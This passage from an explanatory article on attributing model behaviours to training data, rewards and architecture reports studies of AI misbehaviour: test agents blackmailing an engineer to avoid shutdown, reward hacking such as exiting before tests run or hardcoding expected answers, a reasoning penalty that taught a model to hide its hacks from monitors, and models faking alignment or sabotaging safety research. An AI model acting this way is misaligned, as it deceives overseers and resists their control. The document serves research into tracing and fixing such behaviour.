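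Koh and Liang checked the formula by repeatedly retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits, leaving out a different one of its 500 most influential examples each time. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. But the derivation assumes that the average penalty has a single, bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it, and deep networks usually violate both assumptions. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews studies in which the estimates did not match the results of retraining deep networks. It attributes the gaps to the shape of the penalty, the random starting parameters and the course of training.

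### Making the estimate affordable

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and language models have billions of parameters. Methods for large models therefore approximate the Hessian or do without it.

One approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately, ignoring how parameters in different layers interact, and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes a few million numbers instead of a trillion. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with at least 810 million parameters. It checked the results against another theoretical measure of influence, not against retraining. The influence patterns varied with model size, so findings from a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

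In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), Garima, Liu and colleagues avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run and credits each example with the improvement it produced. A training step on example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so it lowers the penalty on a test case $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$. If the two gradients are (2, −1) and (3, 1), their dot product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the penalty by about 0.05. In practice, TracIn adds this up over a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

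$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{k}\eta_k\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla\ell(z',\theta_k).$$

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on an image classifier after mislabelling 10% of the training images. More than 80% of the wrong labels appeared in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for two other methods, including influence functions. The ranking depends on which checkpoints are used, however. An early checkpoint gave more weight to mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one to trucks. Barez and colleagues also warn that using only selected checkpoints may make the scores less accurate.

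TracIn also measures something different from the influence function. If the training set contains two copies of an image, removing one may change nothing because the other has the same effect, but TracIn assigns influence to both. This helps investigators find redundant causes, though the score poorly predicts what removing one copy would do.

*TRAK* (2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation, for which influence is much easier to calculate, and compresses each gradient into a shorter list of numbers. The paper applies the method to image classifiers, language models and models that link images to text. Its accuracy is limited by how well the approximation fits the network.

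Other methods compare activations instead of parameters. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction that state would have to move to start the response. It then ranks training examples by how closely they match the bad output. In a test with harmful examples hidden in a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, 99.6% of the top 100 in this ranking were planted, compared with 11% for TracIn. But a method can do well on this test just by recognising examples that resemble the bad output, whether or not they affected the model.

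Probes are cheaper still. In 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri described one in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published by an interpretability company. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers differently before and after DPO, and average the difference in activations between the new and old answers.
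2. For each training pair, calculate the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely the two differences point in the same direction.

Ranking 378,000 pairs this way cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge each pair. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe methods are a first-order approximation of a method based on influence functions, which gives them some theoretical support. But a probe measures how closely a training pair resembles a behaviour, which is only indirect evidence that the pair caused it.

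### Removing the suspects and retraining

Leave-out retraining is a stronger test than a score because it measures the effect of removing examples, which the score only predicts. Investigators retrain the model without the suspected examples and, as a control, retrain it without an equal number of randomly chosen ones instead. The control is necessary because a smaller dataset can weaken a behaviour regardless of which examples are missing. Both versions need to be trained with several random seeds.

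Removing randomly chosen examples may not be an adequate control if the suspect examples share another property. Suppose the carmaker suspects 2,000 night frames in which labellers overlooked a cyclist. Most randomly chosen frames show daylight, so comparing the two removals would confuse the effect of the wrong labels with that of having fewer dark images. Removing 2,000 correctly labelled night frames with cyclists would be a better control, and correcting the labels instead of removing the frames would avoid the problem.

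In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this test to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and trained 12 models for each condition, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
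|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores clearly have some predictive value, since removing different examples moved the misalignment rate in opposite directions. But they did not identify a small group of examples responsible for the misalignment. Every example was bad advice, and training on a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them.

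Paulo and colleagues also compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. In an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did. But filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as effectively as filtering with WildGuard. The examples that look most harmful are therefore not necessarily the ones that contribute most to misalignment. Which examples matter most also depends on the model, since the scores worked best on the model that had produced them.

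The computation needed for retraining limits what investigators can test. The table's four rows represent 48 training runs, 12 per condition, and removing each example separately would have taken more than 70,000. Paulo and colleagues could run their experiment because each run was a short fine-tuning of a fairly small model. Repeating the original training of a frontier model even once would take far more computation, so leave-out tests mostly concern fine-tuning data or smaller models. These tests can also miss a real cause if the remaining data contain near-copies of the removed examples, because the near-copies can produce the same behaviour.

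### BehaviorTrace: attribution against a known cause

Attribution is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples, called rollouts. In October 2026, Nautiyal released BehaviorTrace to test attribution methods in this setting (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*, 2026). Nautiyal planted a cause in order to score each method against a known answer.

The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ten examples of this, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO. This algorithm generates a group of responses to each prompt, here four, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses were eligible for a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. The responses that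 received the bonus are the true causes an attribution method should find.

Retraining without such rollouts confirmed that they matter. It lowered the share of test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while retraining without the same number of random rollouts did not change the share on any of them. These results come from a closely matched earlier setup in which the bonus applied throughout training. There were only 20 test prompts, so a fall of 0.15 is three prompts. On the first seed, the retrained model still produced the word about 65% of the time, which Nautiyal attributes to the ten initial examples.

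The attribution methods looked successful at first. The table shows what share of each method's top-ranked rollouts were true causes. Choosing rollouts at random would give a share of about 0.09. All rollouts from the same training step shared one score.

| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
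| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Size of gradient only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |

But ranking steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all receive the same reward. The planted bonus created differences in reward, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning, regardless of what it was learning. Among early steps with some learning, none of the methods did noticeably better than chance.

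Nautiyal then scored individual responses, using new ones generated from a saved copy of the model because the training logs had not kept the original text. Each method is measured by the probability that it ranks a response with the behaviour above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The figures are corrected for fluency, the probability the model assigns to its own response. Without that correction, fluency alone predicted the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method.

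| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

A researcher who ran only seed 0 would conclude that direction is useless and size works well, while one who ran only seed 1 would conclude the opposite. Even generating new responses from the same seed-1 model lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The strength of the behaviour also varied under identical settings, with the final models producing QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

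On all three seeds, the gradient for the word QZXBT alone pointed in a similar direction to a target built from the model's real responses, but not to one built by placing the word at the start of an artificial reply. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, where a few important words are easily lost.

BehaviorTrace has a single author and covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word. It does not show that attribution fails in general, and Paulo and colleagues found scores that predicted the results of retraining in supervised fine-tuning. The artificial case should also have made the search easier, since searching for QZXBT finds nearly all the true causes. Its controls are still worth adopting. Comparing a method with gradient size takes almost no extra work, and an investigator who skips the comparison could easily mistake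 a training step with large gradients for one that caused the behaviour.

### Causes spread across the dataset

Planted causes are concentrated by design, but natural ones may not be. Xiao and Aranguri found a natural cause that was concentrated in the training data of OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model began to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The highest-ranked training pairs were obviously faulty, because the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

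Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour by 63%, while swapping their accepted and rejected labels instead reduced it by 78%. The swap is useful evidence because it changes only which response training favours. Twenty language models had written the responses, and omitting the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%.

The same kind of probe failed on sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* by asking OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then challenging its correct answers. The model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet the 260,000 training pairs contained no clear examples of giving in. Only 11 showed a user correcting a fact, and in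 those the user was usually asking for an update the model had missed.

Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs had little effect. Blank and colleagues also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full increase. If the pairs contribute roughly equally, a filter that leaves 200,000 of them was unlikely to work.

They found the source by changing how the data were made. In about half the pairs, a large model had written the accepted response and a small model from the same family had written the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that training favoured the small model's responses, the rate was 0.6%. The cause was the difference between the two models, which can't be seen by examining any single pair.

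Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers, and the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates predicted the new model's rate fairly well. But larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so swapping the labels reverses both differences at once. The experiments are strong evidence that the choice of writers affects the new model's sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the cause is the writers' own sycophancy rather than some other difference related to size.

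A behaviour may also resist filtering because the model learned it earlier. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents and tried to remove habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained such a phrase. Yet with every attribution method they used, removing the 10% of documents ranked highest for this habit worked no better than removing a random 10%. Most of the habits they studied appeared even when they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems. They suspect that the model had already learned to play an assistant with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning in a chat format makes it take on that role.

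Refusing harmful requests was the exception. The model refused less after the researchers filtered out the top-ranked documents. Training on coding problems alone did not produce refusals, but adding those documents to the coding problems did. This is good evidence that the behaviour had a cause in the fine-tuning data.

Rosser and Lee's methods had worked in a test on planted data. A model trained on 6,000 documents of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the half of the documents that a probe ranked highest cut this to 2.7%, while removing a random half cut it only to 13.9%. A method that finds a planted cause may still fail on behaviours that arise naturally.

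Investigators tracing a hazard to a model's original training data often can't see that data. To find out where the persona features behind emergent misalignment came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million public web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many of these documents concerned villains, domination or manipulation. Features related to sarcasm, however, responded to documents on very different subjects that shared a mocking tone.

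Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Lightly edited versions of the human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment and often made the models incoherent. Questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents did cause it, producing up to 10.4% misaligned answers in one model. Questions and answers written from random documents produced 4.0% in that model under the same settings, so both the content and the question-and-answer form matter. The researchers used a single seed throughout, and they acknowledge that their attribution is correlational. The documents came from a substitute collection, so nobody knows whether the models had originally been trained on them.

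### Data that nobody collected

Attribution scores each example in the training set, so it can't score missing ones. In the braking case, the suspected cause is the shortage of night-time cyclists. An attribution method would still produce a ranking for the missed cyclist, perhaps with dark, empty roads at the top because training on them led the detector to report nothing in the dark. Deleting those frames might make the detector report more cyclists at night, but it might also make the car brake for shadows.

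To test for a gap, engineers have to add data. They can retrain the detector with 2,000 new images of cyclists at night and compare it with one retrained with 2,000 new images of something else. Attribution can help them choose what to add, because TracIn can also estimate how much images the model has never seen would have helped if training had included them. But someone must first suspect the gap and collect or create a few examples.

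Anthropic investigated a possible gap of this kind in its Claude models. In tests set in fictional companies, Claude 4 models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Training meant to make the model behave well had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities.
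- Safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, whereas the tests put the model in charge of tasks such as handling a company's email.

A lack of similar situations in the training data seems to explain only part of the gap. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation much like those in the tests and did not give in. The misalignment rate, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

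Another dataset worked equally well with far less text. In it, the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, but uses no tools and faces no temptation itself. The model had apparently lacked examples of the reasons for behaving well more than practice with tools. Training on this dataset also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment than training on imitations of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

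In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

These results support the claim that safety training had a gap. Adding several kinds of material reduced the behaviour, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The case against the other two explanations is less complete. It rests mainly on the finding that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model without the new documents. But that training used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so the finding is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities had encouraged the behaviour.

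The origin of the behaviour is even less certain. Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" learned how AI systems are expected to behave from science fiction, where they often behave badly. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. But that shows only that the model associates worse behaviour with other AI characters, which it could have learned from news reports, online arguments about AI or stories about ruthless humans.

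The success of the new stories doesn't prove that science fiction caused the behaviour, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as correct health advice did for OpenAI's insecure-code model. In an early test of the stories alone, Kutasov and colleagues also compared the new model with one that had received no additional documents, so any stories about kind characters might have produced some of the benefit. To test the science-fiction explanation, researchers would have to train two models from the start on the same amount of fiction, one with stories about dangerous AI and one without, and compare how often each resorts to blackmail.

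## Tracing the behaviour to the training objective

An objective can make a model dangerous even if the training data are sound. In the braking case, suppose the objective gives the detector one penalty point for every object it misses and one for every false alarm. If a dark shape has a 30% chance of being a cyclist, the average penalty is 0.3 points for ignoring it and 0.7 for reporting it, so the detector scores better by ignoring it. If the penalty for missing a cyclist were 20 points, the average penalty for ignoring the shape would be 6, and the detector would score better by reporting anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being a cyclist. More night images might make the detector more certain about such shapes, but they would not change the threshold for reporting them.

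Engineers can find a flaw in a training objective by reading it when the objective is a single formula. Language models are harder to check because developers train them on many rewards at once, some of which come from users or other models.

### How an objective causes a hazard

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output $y$ for an input $x$, and training adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

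$$\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y),$$

where each $r_k$ is one reward, such as a point for passing a test, and $w_k$ is its weight.

The simplest flaw is a missing term, such as the forgotten penalty for near misses in the DeepSTPA example. Without that penalty, even a tiny reward for saving time makes a near miss worthwhile.

Developers often can't score what they want directly, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies it. For example, a coding model earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests. The model can pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes two ways to do this: end the program before any test runs, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers.

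Rewards that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. Adding a reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones, including any that were suppressing a bad behaviour.

A reward can change behaviour in settings where developers never applied it. A model uses the same parameters in every conversation, so training that makes it more playful in one mode may make it more playful in every mode.

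### Auditing the rewards

To test whether a reward caused a behaviour, engineers can work through five steps:

1. List every reward, its weight, when it applies and what information it receives.
2. Collect outputs with and without the behaviour for the same inputs, and compare how each reward scores them.
3. Measure how often the behaviour occurs in copies of the model saved throughout training, both where the suspected reward applies and where it doesn't.
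4. Remove or reweight that one reward and retrain with several seeds.
5. Measure the behaviour again, along with whatever the reward was supposed to improve.

Even a small difference in step 2 can matter. In a simplified model of training, each training step multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If responses containing a certain word earn 0.05 more than the rest, the word's odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.05}$ per training step, or about 148 after 100 steps. A word that began in one response in 1,000 would end up in about 13% of them. Real training doesn't follow this model exactly, because changing the parameters for one response also affects others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures, so researchers can test competing explanations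 of why a trait became more common.

Matching outputs by input does not completely isolate the behaviour, because responses that mention goblins may also be funnier and may be rewarded for the humour instead. Engineers can separate the two effects by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the edited response. This needs no retraining, so it is easy to add to step 2.

The first measurement in step 3 should use the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the behaviour is already common then, the rewards are probably not its main source. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from the original training and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. The team does not extend this claim to other companies' models.

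Only step 4 tests whether the reward caused the behaviour in training. Attribution scores are a poor substitute, given how badly they did on the planted reward in BehaviorTrace. Step 5 covers more than the original behaviour because changing a reward can have side effects. In *TRACE* (2026), which trains agents to find causes in data, adding a reward for completely correct answers raised the share of such answers from 59.6% to 75.7%, but on cases with no signal to find, the share fell from 64% to 49%.

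### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the most detailed public account of a reward audit, describes a harmless habit in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

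The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore higher than elsewhere by a factor of

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

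A ratio this large helps narrow the search for a cause, but it doesn't establish that a reward is responsible, because the prompt itself encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number consistent with that percentage is 21, with 16 scoring higher. If the 21 datasets were independent and each equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would do so about 1.3% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that the reward favoured these outputs, but not that the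 words themselves caused the higher scores, since OpenAI describes no test with edited responses.

The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, yet the creatures also appeared without that prompt. OpenAI tracked mentions of them with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. But another cause acting in both cases, such as a second reward that favours colourful language, could also produce this pattern.

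OpenAI also proposes that a feedback loop reinforced the habit. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a rewarded habit can enter the training data and become stronger. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

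| Link in the explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Creature words are concentrated in Nerdy responses | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward scores outputs with creatures higher | Measured |
| This preference made the words more common in Nerdy responses | Inferred |
| Mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt | Measured |
| The rise without the prompt came from Nerdy training | Inferred |
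| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words | Measured |
| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | Inferred |

The repair does not show whether the inferred links are correct. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data together, and it reports no retraining with only the reward removed. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the company withdrew the Nerdy option, but they would have fallen even if the reward had had no effect. Giving the affected users ordinary responses would alone have cut total mentions by about 66%.

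GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it launched without the Nerdy option. This is consistent with the habit having spread through training, but also with a source unrelated to the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the habit, which does not address the cause.

Four training runs, each repeated with several seeds, could separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused data: one with both, one without the reward, one with filtered data, and one with both changes. The filtered runs might still show the habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Gemini had picked up from the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples. Two of the traits disappeared when a different model answered a small set of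 the prompts, but not when those prompts were deleted. A model that often mentions goblins may similarly pass on its style through text that doesn't mention them.

OpenAI's explanation is probably right that the Nerdy reward contributed. The size of that contribution remains unknown.

### Changes that passed their tests separately

The update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025 is harder to trace to one reward. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

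OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Developers then add two rewards, one for user ratings and one for keeping the conversation going, each with a weight of 0.3. Both give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. With only one of the added rewards, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.95 against 0.87, but with both, the flattering answer scores 1.14 against 1.10.

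| Rewards in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary and ratings | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Primary and conversation length | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| All three | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The candid answer scores highest when the developers test either new reward alone, but not when they use both. Removing either reward would put the candid answer back on top, so each passes the but-for test. A team that removed only the ratings would fix the immediate problem but keep a reward that still favours flattery.

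Testing the combined model should have caught the problem, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Results from its other behavioural tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, finished the rollout on April 25 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

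Returning to the old version tested the update's changes only in combination. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change "may have played a part". The company saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. To find out how much each change contributed, developers would have to retrain the model with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy each time.

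### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a run that Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, compares its beginning with its end:

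| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts therefore fell sharply, while shortcuts seem to have become more common. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

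In a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning hacks. The evidence that the penalty also caused more hacking is weaker, because models often learn to exploit tests during reinforcement learning without such a penalty.

Other parts of an objective can also cause a model's written reasoning to omit its cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. In some runs they added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, models could learn to cheat while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt at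 the problem. An investigator who finds hidden cheating should therefore check for a KL penalty as well.

Engineers have to check what text each reward receives during training as well as what it was designed to score, because a list of the designed targets would not have revealed Google's accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The post reports that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

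### When cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

Reward hacking, such as cheating on programming tests, can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes how Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it on coding tasks from the company's own production training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned.

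Preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and changing the prompt used during training each reduced the wider misbehaviour. The last measure, called inoculation prompting, involves telling the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable while keeping the reward the same. The model still learned to cheat but did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny repeated the central comparison on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained the models on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model had to cheat to pass. The prompt contained hints about the loopholes, and for one group it also included "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". A control group trained on a version with the loopholes closed. The researchers then tested whether the models would deceive users, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring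 system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

| Loopholes | Prompt during training | Learned to cheat | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Hints only | Yes | Clear increase |
| Open | Hints, and cheating declared acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| Closed | Hints only | No | No such increase |

Comparing the first row with the third suggests that the reward for cheating caused the misalignment, and comparing it with the second suggests that the prompt did. Both causes pass the but-for test, so it is true but incomplete to say that the reward caused the misalignment. The misalignment arose from rewarding cheating in a context where cheating was wrong. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking rules learns to be a rule-breaker, while a model rewarded for doing something permitted learns only a way to pass tests.

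The same reward can also affect models differently depending on their earlier training. Jose and Stastny fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find security flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under adversarial questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on the researchers' combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

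In another experiment, the documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After Llama learned to cheat, its moral reasoning focused more on consequences, although neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, but the results suggest that a reward's effect is hard to predict without knowing what the model has already learned.

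The effect also varies between models. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, and most learned to cheat even when the prompt told them not to. Broader misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on the other tests. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the loopholes closed, also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating can't explain the whole change. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit, and the researchers agreed with a reader that the misalignment rates were too low and the results too noisy to say much about it.

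The newest commercial models may be less prone to the initial cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Less cheating would make the wider effects rarer, but it would not show which change to the rewards or prompts was responsible.

A changed prompt can also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when the test prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, as they usually do in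 reinforcement learning.

Diluting the bad examples had a similar result. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as Python code. Engineers who retrain a model with a different reward or prompt should therefore test it on both ordinary inputs and inputs that look like the original training tasks before concluding that they have removed the cause.

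## Separating the effect of architecture from data and objective

Engineers can delete suspected training examples or drop a suspected reward and train again. But a network has to have an architecture, so they can only replace it with another, and two architectures usually differ in several ways at once.

Suppose the carmaker changes the stride of the detector's first layer from 2 to 1, so that the distant cyclist ends up 4 pixels tall instead of 2. The later layers then have four times as many positions to process, so training takes longer and the same computing budget covers fewer images. Each later kernel also spans half as much of the scene in each direction, and the learning rate, tuned for the old network, may not suit the new one. If the new detector misses fewer cyclists, the extra pixels are only one possible reason. The result of enlarging the network would be even harder to interpret.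 A larger network has more capacity, meaning that it can fit more complicated patterns, so it may learn something different from the same images.

### Forty training runs

In a factorial experiment, engineers train a network for every combination of the suspected causes. For the braking case, they could use two datasets (the original, and one in which night-time cyclists replace some daytime images), two architectures (one that halves the image three times, and one that halves it twice) and two objectives (equal penalties, and a heavier penalty for missing a cyclist). Training each of the eight combinations with five seeds takes 40 runs. The table gives invented miss rates for cyclists at night, averaged over the five seeds.

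| Data and downsampling | Equal penalties | Heavier penalty for cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, three halvings | 80% | 76% |
| More night images, three halvings | 74% | 70% |
| Original data, two halvings | 72% | 68% |
| More night images, two halvings | 30% | 26% |

The main effect of a factor is the average change it produces across all settings of the others. Here the night images lower the miss rate by 24 points, lighter downsampling by 26 and the heavier penalty by 4. Each figure uses all 40 runs, 20 with the change and 20 without.

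Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. The night images lower the miss rate by 6 points with three halvings and by 42 with two, so the interaction is 36 points. The average effect, 24 points, is therefore far from the effect in either architecture. Engineers who changed one thing at a time from the original detector would have measured improvements of 6, 8 and 4 points. Adding these, they would have expected all three changes together to lower the miss rate to 62%, but it falls to 26%.

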